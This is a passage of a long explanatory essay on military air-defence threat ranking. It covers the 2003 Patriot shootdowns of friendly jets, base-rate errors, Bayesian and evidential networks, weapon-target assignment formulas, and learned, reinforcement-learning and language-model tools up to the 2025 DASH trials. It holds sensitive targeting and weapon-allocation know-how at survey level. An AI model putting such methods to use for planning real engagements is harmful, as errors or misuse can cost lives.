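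Accounts differ on what the computer got wrong. In 2007 Hawley wrote that it had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile, and NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that two batteries had done so. In Hawley's 2017 account, the track was a phantom and the jet happened to be nearby. A narrower classification rule might stop a computer from mistaking jets for missiles, but it would not necessarily remove phantoms. If the track was a phantom and the same interference affected both radars, the second battery's report added little confirmation.

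### The causes that went beyond one battery

A Defense Science Board task force considered all three incidents together and identified three shortfalls, one of which was the very poor performance of Mode 4 IFF. The task force had expected this because many exercises had shown the same thing, and it was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. The Tornado's silent transponder was therefore an instance of a known problem, and a classification rule that counted silence as a sign of a missile was bound to be applied to silent friendly aircraft again.

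The next shortfall was poor information sharing. The links between Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft were inadequate, as were the means of matching their tracks, and a battery could be "very much alone". Commanders tended to assume that these systems exchanged and matched tracks routinely.

The third was the way crews operated Patriot. The procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of fighting the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1.

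It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and at least eight of the engagements succeeded. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Any change that made crews slower to fire would have put some of that protection at risk.

### Why a good classifier can be wrong about most of its alarms

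The ratio matters because the meaning of an alarm depends on the base rate. Suppose that a classifier flags 95% of missiles and wrongly flags 5% of friendly aircraft. If p is the share of tracks that are missiles, the chance that a flagged track is a missile is

0.95p / (0.95p + 0.05(1 − p)).

The accuracy figures are invented, but the last row below uses the numbers of missiles and sorties from 2003:

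| Missiles | Friendly aircraft | Missiles flagged | Aircraft flagged | Chance that a flagged track is a missile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 50 | 950 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 9 | 41,000 | 8.6 | 2,050 | 0.4% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. When half of the tracks are missiles, a crew that fires at every alarm is right 19 times in 20. When one track in 20 is a missile, the same crew is right half the time. At the 2003 ratio, there would be about 240 false alarms for each real one. If firing on a friendly aircraft and letting a missile through were equally bad, the crew should ignore the alarm unless they had other evidence.

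A Patriot crew can seek other evidence by sending an IFF query. If enemy missiles never answer and one friendly aircraft in ten fails to, silence multiplies the odds of a missile by ten, which raises the chance from 0.4% to about 4%. The crew that shot down the Tornado could not properly make even that adjustment because, according to the Ministry of Defence, the software already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of its signs of a missile. A crew that saw the missile symbol, sent a query and took the silence as confirmation would have counted the same fact twice.

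A 5% error rate over 41,000 sorties would have meant 2,050 aircraft shot down, so Patriot's real rate was clearly far lower. US units made eleven engagements, nine of ballistic missiles and two that destroyed friendly jets. That is one loss per 20,500 sorties, but friendly aircraft made up 18% of the engagements. Crews fired at a supposed anti-radiation missile only once, and it was a Tornado. Sorties also undercount the chances for misidentification, because one flight could pass many radars. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which gave even a very rare failure many chances to occur.

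The base rate varies during a campaign, so a campaign-wide ratio does not fit every moment. If a warning satellite has just seen several launches, a far larger share of the tracks in the next few minutes will be missiles. If the same imaginary classifier processed nine missiles and 50 friendly aircraft during a raid, it would flag 8.6 missiles and 2.5 aircraft on average, and 77% of its alarms would be right. Automatic mode is much easier to defend in those minutes than on a quiet night when friendly jets are returning to base.

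The coalition feared that ballistic missiles might carry chemical warheads, so letting one through could have been much worse than losing a jet. An anti-radiation missile mainly threatens the radar and the people near it, so commanders had a reason to demand stronger evidence before a crew fired at a suspected one, but the rules of engagement did not require it.

Training probably made the base rate harder to appreciate. Instructors present missiles in drills so that crews can practise shooting them down. A crew that has seen mostly threats on its screens will have learned that alarms are nearly always right, as in the first row of the table, and nothing in the equipment would have shown that the conditions in the last row now applied.

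### Inattentive crews or a faulty system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to make operators vigilant at the right time. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and blamed the shootdowns partly on a "lack of vigilance" and absolute trust in automation.

Hawley, who led the work, thought this demand was nearly impossible to meet. Laboratory studies had already measured lapses in operators' attention, and operators also need time to work out what is happening when the machine fails. Staffing made the problem worse. Hawley quotes the conclusion that having "two people inside a van" run engagements was no longer viable, and notes that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in the key posts. In his view, an automated system with a badly trained crew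 is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is in.

That account fits the laboratory findings on reliable automation better than it fits the Tornado shootdown. The crew noticed the symbol at once and sent the IFF query, so they had not stopped watching. A fully alert crew in the same van would have seen the same symbol, received no reply to the query and also lacked the data link. The published findings include no on-screen information that contradicted the label. Without such evidence, the shot does not show automation bias in the strict sense, though it does show how much the Army had relied on the software.

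The case against design and command is stronger. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, and the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* describes an exercise in March 2000 in which the system twice targeted friendly aircraft. According to Hawley, developers did not fully correct the fault, and operators' training did not include the warnings. Tests had never checked the assumption that crews could make up for the fault. Knowing how reliable a device was had helped people in the infantry experiment, but Patriot crews had been told to trust the system without question.

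In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley divides the blame between "undisciplined automation" by designers and "automation misuse" by crews, which are close to what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse and misuse. He traces the crews' failings to decisions that developers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. His account is largely compatible with the view that the crews followed doctrine, because he thinks doctrine gave them a task at which people usually fail.

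Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he had a stake in this explanation, but it is also more credible because he predicted this kind of error before it happened. His team worked after the shootdowns from documents, interviews and observation, and did not compare the crews who fired with the many who had the same training and never hit a friendly aircraft. Better evidence came from a later test of new Patriot software, in which different crews again engaged friendly aircraft in similar conditions. Those crews were also poorly trained, so the test could not separate the effects of design from those of training, but it makes individual carelessness an unlikely explanation.

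Both governments agreed that the crew that shot down the Tornado had obeyed its rules, but NBC News reported that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures in the F/A-18 shootdown. The public summary did not say which procedures. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found there was enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley called this hindsight bias. The evidence is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was on the director's screen or how many seconds remained to act on it. In *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004), White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, said he did not hold the soldiers personally responsible.

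Commanders were also better placed than the crews to see the base-rate problem. They knew roughly how many aircraft would fly each day and what missiles Iraq had, and they had weeks to narrow the classification rule, load the codes and route returning jets away from the batteries. The two people in the van near the Tornado's base had at most a minute, and they could not see the air traffic that would have shown them how unlikely a missile was.

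## Ranking with probabilities and assigning weapons, from the 2000s

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol would have looked the same whether the evidence was strong or weak. Weighted scores have a similar fault. A score of 0.68 does not mean that a track is 68% likely to be hostile, and it does not show whether radar measured the cues or somebody guessed them.

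Early expert systems had no good way to handle uncertain knowledge. Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues, in *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment* (2009), consider this the main drawback of those systems. Bayesian networks, which date from the mid-1980s, gave designers a good way to handle uncertainty and became the main technique in published work on threat assessment.

Hammond (2017), in *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, makes a similar case against if-then rules. A rule such as "if there is no IFF reply and the aircraft is military, the threat is high" requires each condition to be either true or false, but sensor readings are uncertain and sometimes missing. Fuzzy sets do not solve this problem, because they account for the vagueness of a word like "close" but not for uncertainty in the measured distance.

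An officer can also weigh a probability against the stakes. If shooting down an airliner is again ten times as bad as missing an attacker, firing is worthwhile only when the probability that the track is hostile exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. A weighted score has no such threshold, because a given score doesn't correspond to a particular chance of being wrong.

### A small Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts joined by arrows. Each arrow runs from one fact to another whose probability depends on it, and a table gives the probabilities. In an invented example, the first fact is whether a track is hostile. Arrows run from it to the track's course and to its response to an IFF query.

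One track in ten is hostile, so the odds start at 1 to 9. Suppose that 80% of hostile tracks head towards the defended asset but only 20% of harmless ones do. A closing course is then four times likelier if the track is hostile. Suppose also that 90% of hostile tracks fail to answer an IFF query, compared with 10% of harmless ones, which makes silence nine times likelier if the track is hostile. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, multiplies the odds by each ratio in turn:

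| Evidence so far | Odds that the track is hostile | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Closing course | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Closing course and IFF silence | 36 to 9, or 4 to 1 | 80% |

If the defenders' own IFF equipment is broken and cannot pick up replies, every aircraft seems silent, so this one's silence is not evidence of whether it is hostile. The odds stay at 4 to 9 and the probability at 31%. The Patriot battery in the Tornado case had this problem with Mode 1.

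Often the crew does not know whether the equipment works. The network can include its condition as another uncertain fact, with an arrow to the IFF response. If there is a 20% chance that the equipment is broken, the probability of silence is

hostile: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92
harmless: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28.

Silence is now only 3.3 times likelier if the track is hostile, and the final probability is 59%.

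The silence is also evidence of an equipment fault, raising its probability from 20% to 42%. If an airliner that the crew has already identified also fails to answer, the probability of a fault rises to 88%, and the probability that the first track is hostile drops to 37%, although nothing about that track has changed. In a weighted sum, by contrast, silence adds the same amount to the score however many friendly aircraft are also silent, unless the designer has written a special rule.

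Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If a second radar reports the same closing course and someone multiplies by four again, the odds become 16 to 1 and the probability 94%, without any new fact about the aircraft. A designer can prevent this by connecting both reports to a single course in the diagram, but must first notice that they describe the same course.

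The results also depend heavily on numbers that are hard to obtain. Hostile tracks are rare, so the ratios may have to come from experts' estimates. The base rate can matter even more. If one track in 1,000 is hostile, rather than one in ten, the same course and silence give a probability of only 3.5%.

Hammond's own example shows how much can depend on an assumption. It has three uncertain facts: whether a target is capable of an attack, whether it has hostile intent, and whether it is a threat. Hammond assumes that 90% of targets are capable, and that 70% of capable targets and 20% of the others are hostile. A capable and hostile target is certainly a threat. The chance is 20% if it is only hostile, 10% if it is only capable, and zero if it is neither. Adding up the four cases gives

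0.9 × 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0 = 0.661.

Hammond concludes that there is a 66.1% probability that the target is a threat. But the calculation uses no observations of any particular target, so the figure depends only on the assumptions. Assuming that 10% of capable targets are hostile, instead of 70%, would lower it to 17.5%.

### Separating ignorance from doubt

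A 50% chance that a track is hostile may reflect strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all. An evidential network distinguishes these cases using a theory that Dempster introduced in 1967 and Shafer later extended. In this theory, a total belief of 1 is divided among sets of possibilities, so some of it can be assigned to "friendly or non-friendly" without favouring either.

Benavoli and colleagues built such a network for air combat. One of its rules assumes that when an aircraft does not answer an IFF query, it is non-friendly in only 10 to 30% of cases. The network turns this range into three amounts:

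- 0.1 for "non-friendly"
- 0.7 for "friendly"
- 0.2 for "friendly or non-friendly"

The last amount represents ignorance. The belief that the aircraft is non-friendly is 0.1, and it would rise to 0.3 if all the uncommitted belief were added to it. After a correct reply, however, the belief that the aircraft is friendly is at least 0.95.

The whole model has 13 variables and rates threat from 0 to 10. The threat is the sum of hostile intent, from 0 to 6, and capability, from 0 to 4. Intent is itself a sum:

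intent = E + 2R + C + P + N,

where each letter is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. E stands for evasive manoeuvres, R for an active fire-control radar, C for countermeasures such as jamming, P for a political climate of war and N for a non-friendly aircraft. Capability adds the range of the aircraft's weapons to the imminence of an attack, each on a scale from 0 to 2.

So the model still contains a weighted score, with weights that its designers chose for illustration. They tested three inputs and found that the fire-control radar affected the result most, which did not surprise them because they had given it double weight. The network also carries uncertainty about the inputs through to the result, but it cannot show that the weights are right.

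Carrying the uncertainty through takes a lot of computation. The 13 variables have 2,661,120 possible combinations of values, and a computer processing them all together had not finished after 48 hours. The researchers instead removed the variables one at a time, each time combining only the parts of the model involving that variable. This method gives exactly the same answer and took three to five seconds. When new evidence arrives, the computer repeats only the steps the evidence affects.

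When the network has no information about an aircraft, all of the belief stays uncommitted. Before showing a result, the network converts beliefs to ordinary probabilities by dividing uncommitted belief equally among the possibilities, so each of the 11 threat levels gets about 9%. Strong but evenly balanced evidence could produce the same result, so the final probabilities don't preserve the method's distinction between that case and having no information. Hammond suggests that a range might serve officers better, and leaves the question to specialists in human factors.

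An operator is also probably never totally ignorant about a new track. If experience shows that nine tracks in ten are harmless, the operator already knows something useful about the next one. A flat result averages 5, so an aircraft nobody knows anything about would rank as a medium threat.

### When two suspicious signs cancel out

Another of the model's rules has the same range as the IFF rule: an aircraft that does not match a filed flight plan is non-friendly in 10 to 30% of cases. One would expect an aircraft that shows both signs to look more suspicious than one that shows either. To combine them, Dempster's rule multiplies the amounts from the two sources, discards the contradictory combinations and rescales the rest:

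non-friendly: (0.1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 × 0.2) / 0.86 = 0.06
friendly: (0.7 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.7 × 0.2) / 0.86 = 0.90

The belief that the aircraft is non-friendly falls from 0.10 to 0.06. Each rule already accounts for most silent or unscheduled aircraft being friendly, so combining the rules counts this twice. A Bayesian calculation keeps the base rate separate. If 10% of aircraft are non-friendly and each sign alone would raise that to 20%, the two together raise it to 36%.

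Hammond reran the model with the original software, including a case in which every indicator pointed to the highest threat. Calculating that case by hand from the published rules gives level 10 a probability of about 5%, but Hammond's run gave 40%. The run's figures match a version of the two rules in which the confidence is at least 10%, with no upper limit. That version avoids the problem because two signs raise the belief from 0.10 to 0.19. Still, an officer who had read the published rules would have misunderstood how the software treated a silent aircraft.

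### A version for warships

Hammond also adapted the network for warships, in a desk study for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The new model has 16 variables, and Hammond consulted navy experts about it. Entering one example, in which a target had its fire-control radar on in peacetime, took more than 1,000 lines of code. The model spread the probability over threat levels 5 to 10, with more weight on 6 and 7. Hammond warns against drawing any conclusion from this result until someone has validated the software.

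The study favours evidential networks over Bayesian ones, which Hammond calls "particularly limited" in representing what a crew knows. But it compares the two methods only in principle, without running them on the same tracks. The broken IFF equipment shows that a Bayesian network can also represent some kinds of ignorance, if the designer includes what might be wrong. The evidential method needs fewer exact numbers, but its rules are harder to write and check. Later work, such as *Explainability in threat assessment with evidential networks and sensitivity spaces* (Kowalski, Zocholl and Jousselme, 2020), has tried to make evidential networks easier to follow.

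In Hammond's model, weather and the risk of hitting friendly forces also affect a target's priority. If two targets are equally dangerous, the one in open water ranks above the one close to friendly ships. That may be the right order in which to shoot, but an officer who took the lower rank as a sign of lower danger might stop watching the second target.

### Why a ranking is not an assignment

Researchers have studied weapon assignment as a problem in its own right since the 1950s. Asadi Ghanbari, Mohammadnia and colleagues, in *A Survey on Weapon Target Allocation Models and Applications*, give the basic version. The aim is to minimise

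F = Σᵢ Vᵢ Πₖ (1 − Pᵢₖ)^xᵢₖ,

where Vᵢ is the value of threat i, meaning how much it matters to stop it, and Pᵢₖ is the probability that weapon k would stop it. The exponent xᵢₖ is 1 if the weapon goes to that threat and 0 if it does not. The product is the probability that the threat survives every weapon sent against it, so F is the total value of the threats expected to get through.

Take two threats, A with a value of 10 and B with a value of 9. Interceptor X stops either with a probability of 0.8. Interceptor Y stops A with a probability of 0.7 but B with only 0.1, perhaps because B flies too low for it. If both interceptors fire, there are four options:

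| X goes to | Y goes to | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | 10 × 0.2 + 9 × 0.9 = 10.1 |
| B | A | 10 × 0.3 + 9 × 0.2 = 4.8 |
| A | A | 10 × 0.2 × 0.3 + 9 = 9.6 |
| B | B | 10 + 9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 11.6 |

Software that works down the ranking assigns the best interceptor, X, to A and leaves Y for B. This more than doubles the expected loss compared with the best option, even though the ranking is correct and X is the better weapon against A. The method ignores what else X could have done. Y is nearly as good as X against A but almost useless against B.

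The best assignment may look wrong to an officer because it sends the weaker interceptor against the top-ranked threat, A. An officer who sent the stronger one instead would raise the expected loss from 4.8 to 10.1. To recognize the mistake, the officer would need to see what happens to B, as well as the ranking and each weapon's chance against A.

Methods that take one threat at a time are called greedy. Naeem and colleagues assert that most semi-automated systems work this way and fail when there are many targets, though they do not measure how often. Their alternative uses a "stable marriage" algorithm. Each threat and each weapon has a ranked list of partners, and the algorithm looks for pairings in which no threat and weapon are both higher on each other's lists than their assigned partners. But a stable set of pairings may not have the lowest expected loss. If the lists in the example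 are ranked by how much expected loss each pairing removes, A is paired with X and B with Y, and the expected loss is again 10.1.

If all the weapons are identical, a greedy method finds the best possible assignment by sending each weapon in turn where it most reduces the expected loss. Efficient exact methods also exist when no threat can receive more than one weapon.

The general problem is much harder. Roux and van Vuuren credit Lloyd and Witsenhausen with showing that it is NP-complete, which means that no known method always finds the best answer quickly as the numbers grow. With 15 interceptors and 20 threats, each interceptor can go to any threat or stay unused, so there are 21¹⁵, or about 7 × 10¹⁹, assignments. A computer that checked a billion a second would need more than 2,000 years to check them all. Practical systems can use shortcuts that find a good assignment without proving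 it is the best.

### What the formula leaves out

In this formula, another shot never increases the expected loss and usually lowers it. Minimising F therefore gives no reason to spare a track that is probably an airliner. Suppose the track with a 31% chance of being hostile has a value of 1 if it is an attacker, and shooting down an airliner counts as a loss of 10. A shot certain to hit would prevent an expected loss of 0.31 but cause one of 6.9. Either somebody has to decide which tracks are legitimate targets before the software assigns weapons, or the designer has to add a penalty for wrong shots to the formula.

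The formula also treats threats as separate, even when several are attacking the same place. Suppose that three missiles are heading for an airfield and one for an equally important fuel depot. A single hit destroys either, every missile that gets through will hit, and the defenders have two interceptors that each work 80% of the time. If the four missiles have equal values, F is minimised by sending the interceptors against any two different missiles. If both of those are heading for the airfield, the third missile destroys the airfield and the fourth destroys the depot. Sending both interceptors against the missile heading for the depot would give the depot a 96% chance of survival.

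A formula that maximises the value of the surviving assets would find that answer. Asadi Ghanbari and colleagues call this a preferential defence, because it may give up one asset to save another. It requires knowing where each threat is going, so they consider it suitable for ballistic missiles, whose targets are easier to predict. They prefer the first formula when the enemy's aims are unclear. Naeem and colleagues likewise warn that a preferential defence is very sensitive to uncertain data. Because intent is difficult to judge, the choice of weapons is affected as well as the ranking.

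The timing of shots also matters. Two interceptors that each have an 80% chance of success will stop a missile 96% of the time, whether the crew fires them together or one after the other. If the crew can wait to see whether the first one hits, they will use only 1.2 interceptors on average instead of 2, but the second shot may come too late. Models that plan over several stages can account for this trade-off, but they require a much larger calculation. Solving each stage separately is easier, but this greedy approach may use up a weapon that a later stage needs.

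### Testing the rankings and assignments

Truter (2016), in *Development and Demonstration of a Performance Evaluation Framework*, found no general framework in the open literature for evaluating systems that rank threats and assign weapons, and so built one for ground-based air defence. The framework simulates the whole defence and measures survivability, economy, the effectiveness of engagements and adaptability. Evaluators can therefore see whether a ranking error affects the defended assets. Swapping the top two threats may do no harm if the defenders have plenty of interceptors, but it may decide which asset survives if they have only one.

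Truter demonstrated the framework on a hypothetical scenario, and Benavoli and colleagues used an imaginary intruder. Johansson and Falkman, whose 2008 Bayesian network for air defence Hammond cites, reviewed existing threat evaluation algorithms and then analysed their own on a synthetic scenario. These tests have the same limits as the tests of the scoring methods. A test on many tracks that were later identified would also show whether a model's probabilities are accurate. If a model rates 100 tracks as 80% likely to be hostile and only 50 are, that probability is too high. Testing a weighted score this way requires first deciding what probability each score represents.

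Starý, Marek and Bilinová (2026), in *Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence*, used simulation to compare two ways of assigning weapons. In each run, 15 weapons of four kinds faced 20 threats, from small drones to a ballistic missile. The simpler method took the closest threat first and gave it the first available weapon that could reach it in time. The other scored every possible pairing of weapon and threat by the chance of interception, the time left and the cost. With a balanced set of weights, the averages over 150 runs were:

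| Measure | Closest threat first | Scored pairings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons assigned | 10.67 | 11.13 |
| Threats stopped | 5.91 | 6.54 |
| Threats that got through | 14.09 | 13.46 |

Scoring the pairings stopped about 11% more threats for about 1% more money. Part of the gain came from using more of the weapons, and the rest from choosing better pairings, which raised the number of threats stopped per weapon from 0.55 to 0.59. About two-thirds of the threats got through with or without scoring.

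The count also gives a cheap drone and a ballistic missile equal weight, so it does not show which method would have prevented more damage. Because the simpler method took the first usable weapon instead of the best one, the comparison cannot show how much harm came from ranking on distance alone and how much from a careless choice of weapon. Starý and colleagues used generic figures for the weapons and did not check the results against real firings.

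## Learned rankings and threats in several domains, 2017 to 2026

A person usually supplies the numbers in a weighted score or a Bayesian network, whereas a learned model's numbers come from examples. Developers collect many tracks labeled with an answer, such as "hostile" or "harmless", and a training procedure adjusts the model's weights until its answers are close to the labels. By 2026 researchers had trained such models, mostly on simulated data, to classify aircraft, predict how engagements would go and choose which drones to shoot first.

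### How a model learns its weights

Suppose a model uses two cues, urgency (u) and course (c), each on a scale from 0 to 1. It estimates the probability that a track is hostile as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁u + w₂c)),

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Both start at 0, which gives every track a probability of 50%. After each example, the procedure works out the error, which is 1 − p for a hostile track and −p for a harmless one. It then adds the error times the cue's value to that cue's weight. Two invented examples change the weights like this:

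| Example | Urgency | Course | Estimate before the update | New w₁ | New w₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Harmless | 0.9 | 0.1 | 57% | −0.26 | 0.39 |

The weight on course increases because the hostile aircraft was heading for the defended asset and the harmless one was not. Urgency ends up with a negative weight because the harmless aircraft happened to be able to arrive sooner. Such coincidences tend to even out over thousands of examples, but only if the examples resemble the air traffic the model will be used to rank.

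A neural network puts layers of similar sums between the cues and the answer, so it can learn combinations of cues that would otherwise need if-then rules. *Wavelet Neural Network Using Multiple Wavelet Functions in Target Threat Assessment*, from 2013, describes a small network that passes six cues, including speed, height and jamming, through 12 intermediate units to produce a single threat value.

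The designer of a learned model chooses the training examples, the answers it should learn and the penalty for each kind of mistake, and those choices determine the weights. The designer no longer has to decide whether urgency deserves a weight of 0.50 or 0.52. The learned weights are also harder to review, because an officer can read three weights but not several thousand.

### Where the answers come from

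Researchers have few real tracks of known identity, so they train models on answers from rules, experts or simulations, and a model can reproduce the faults of any of these sources.

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) sorts aircraft into hostile, suspicious and non-hostile. The definitions combine how dangerous the type of aircraft is, rated on three levels, with whether it is behaving like an attacker. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions, learned the categories from six features and classified 93% of the test set correctly. That score measures how well the tree reproduces the definitions, but not whether they match what pilots intend. The definitions also overlap, since an attacking aircraft on the middle level counts as both hostile and suspicious. The accuracy figure needs a baseline as well,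 because if 93% of the aircraft in a test were non-hostile, a program that labelled every aircraft non-hostile would also score 93%.

Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Engagement Decision Support for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat*, ran 3,729 missions containing 10,316 engagements in the Brazilian Air Force's simulator. They scored the engagements with an index of success based on experts' experience. Their model predicted an engagement's average score from the situation just before it began. It accounted for close to 80% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of 0.05. From these figures, always predicting the overall average would have given a typical error of about 0.11, so the model roughly halved the error. The prediction can help a pilot decide whether to engage, but it does not rank the aircraft by danger.

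Other models estimate quantities that a ranking or a weapon assignment could use. In *Deep Learning Based Situation Awareness for Multiple Missiles Evasion*, Scukins, Klein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on detailed simulations to predict how a drone would fare against several missiles under different strategies. The software then recommends the least risky strategy to the drone's operator. *PoKER* (2026) estimates the chance that an air-to-air missile will destroy its target, an input to the weapon assignment formula. Its developers released their code, but the data are classified, so outsiders cannot fully reproduce the results.

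### Learning from simulated raids

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulation, receives a score and gradually comes to favour the actions that led to better scores. Nobody supplies the right answer for each track.

Palmas (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, used this method to protect three zones, worth 2, 5 and 10 points, from 50 explosive drones. Four weapons defended the zones, and each needed time to turn and reload. At every step, the program chose which drone each weapon would target. It received noisy data on the drones' positions and explosive power but none on their destinations. When a drone hit a zone, the program lost points equal to the drone's explosive power times the zone's value.

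Training took 80 million simulation steps. Each step represents at least a tenth of a second, so the program trained on at least three months of continuous raids, far more than any crew will experience. Over hundreds of simulated raids, the trained program allowed less damage on average than a hand-written rule.

The penalty counts damage from the whole raid, which helps explain how a learned policy can beat a rule. Shooting the most dangerous drone first may mean turning a weapon all the way round while three others get through. Unlike a formula that scores each drone separately, a program penalized for all the damage can learn to avoid this.

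The drones in the simulation followed paths fixed in advance and did not react to the defence. All 50 were hostile, so the program learned the order in which to fire at them but could not learn to spare friendly aircraft. The simulated area was 200 metres across, and Palmas trained and tested the program in the same simulator.

More training would not remove these limits, because it improves the program only on situations the simulator already includes. The false missile track that led to the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003 seems to have come from radar interference, and a model trained in a simulator without such interference would not have been trained on such tracks.

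Other researchers have worked with games. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Threat Assessment*, used reinforcement learning because it was hard to decide by hand how to weight each attribute of an enemy unit. *Eval-PPO* (2025) describes a threat evaluator for a game in which towers fight off monsters. Its developers changed one feature at a time and found that a monster's threat rose with its speed and closeness and fell when the tower had more ammunition. They were pleased that this matched the intuition behind a hand-written evaluator. The match is reassuring, but any advantage over the hand-written version would have to come from the exact weights or from combinations of features, and changing one feature at a time does not reveal these.

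### What language models and agents add

A neural network that ranks tracks needs numerical input, while a language model can also read a flight plan, a radio log or an intelligence report. This is relevant to one of the difficulties Steinberg described, that nobody can list beforehand what evidence of intent might matter.

Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, gave a language model the job of assigning interceptors. The usual method they describe calculates a cost for each pairing of interceptor and target:

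cost = w₁ × distance + w₂ × relative speed + w₃ × threat level + w₄ × relevance to the mission.

The computer then looks for the assignment with the lowest total cost. They call the weights brittle because a set that suits one scenario may not suit another. In the formula as printed, all four weights are positive, so a higher threat level raises the cost of engaging a target. The computer would therefore avoid the worst threats unless the designer gave them the lowest threat-level numbers.

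In Autenrieb and Ostermann's simulation, software writes the positions, speeds and priorities into a prompt at set times, and the language model replies with an assignment. Conventional guidance steers the interceptors in between. The researchers report more consistent assignments and better attention to the mission's priorities. However, the simulated coordinator had the state of every interceptor, target and asset, so the test excluded missing or mistaken tracks. The language model still has to trade distance against threat level, but nobody can look up the rate at which it does so, or adjust that rate slightly to see which rankings would change.

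An agent goes further by choosing its own sequence of steps. It might search a database of flight plans, call a scoring program and then draft a warning. This saves an operator time, but a mistake can pass from one step to the next. If the agent searches under the wrong date, it may correctly report that it found no flight plan, and the scoring program, working as designed, may then raise an airliner's threat score.

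Language models also sometimes hallucinate, or invent facts. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) recommends having the software retrieve relevant passages from approved documents and add them to the prompt, which reduces the problem. Armed forces keep some networks disconnected from the internet for secrecy, so they can't use commercial online models there and have to run the model locally. The paper treats such models as aids to understanding, with people remaining in control and accountable.

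### Comparing unlike dangers

Better predictions do not settle how to compare a missile with a drone raid, or either of them with an intruder in a computer network. The usual common measure is expected loss, the probability of harm multiplied by the damage:

expected loss = p × D.

Another measure is the cost of delay, the extra expected loss from dealing with a danger later instead of now. In an invented example, a commander faces a drone raid and a missile:

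| Danger | Probability | Damage | Expected loss | Cost of waiting one minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drone raid | 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Missile | 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The raid ranks first by expected loss, but the missile ranks first by the loss that delay would cause. If the defenders can stop either one completely in one minute, stopping the raid first results in a loss of 10, because the missile arrives in the meantime. Stopping the missile first results in a loss of only 1.

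The answer changes if the defenders can stop only one of them. Stopping the raid then leaves an expected loss of 10, compared with 12 if they stop the missile. Expected loss is the better guide when the defenders must leave something undefended, and the added loss from delay is better when they can reach everything in time. In a large attack, both conditions may hold for different weapons, in which case no single list can be right for all of them.

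The two rankings also differ in how much they depend on uncertain numbers. The missile's probability is estimated at 0.10. Ranking by expected loss would put the missile first if that probability were only slightly higher, above 0.12, while ranking by cost of delay would put the raid first only if it were below 0.01.

The ranking must also account for how long each danger takes to deal with. Suppose that a boat causes 3 units of harm for every minute of delay and takes 3 minutes to stop, while a drone causes 2 units a minute and takes 1 minute to stop. Stopping the boat first makes the drone wait 3 minutes, which adds 6 units of harm. Stopping the drone first makes the boat wait 1 minute, which adds 3. When harm builds at a steady rate, as it does here, the right order comes from dividing each danger's harm per minute by the minutes needed to stop it and starting with the highest result.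 The boat scores 1 and the drone scores 2, so the drone goes first.

The same method can rank a network intrusion, which has no arrival time, by using the chance of damage per minute. If an intruder has a 2% chance each minute of doing 200 points of damage, a minute's delay adds 4 points of expected damage, and the intrusion ranks above the drone raid. If the chance is 0.2%, the delay adds 0.4 points and the intrusion ranks below the raid. Few commanders could say which probability is closer to the true one. If the intruder has altered the tracks, the loss estimates for the other threats on the list are unreliable too.

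The damage figures are also a matter of judgement, because someone has to decide how many burnt fuel tanks equal one life, or how much a working air picture is worth. A learned model's scoring requires the same decision. Palmas set the values of the zones at 2, 5 and 10, and different values could have trained the program to defend different places.

### The DASH trials

The US Air Force published figures from three trials in 2025 that compared AI tools with military staff. The series is called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). According to the defence news site DefenseScoop, the Air Force divides command into 52 kinds of decision, 13 of them in managing a battle, and each trial covers one kind.

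| Trial | Decision | AI tools | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH 1, April | What can and should be done about an object | Error rate "on par" with people | No figure given |
| DASH 2, July | Which weapon to use on a target | About 8 seconds, 10 options | About 16 minutes, 3 options |
| DASH 3, September | A full course of action | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool | About 19 minutes, 48% viable |

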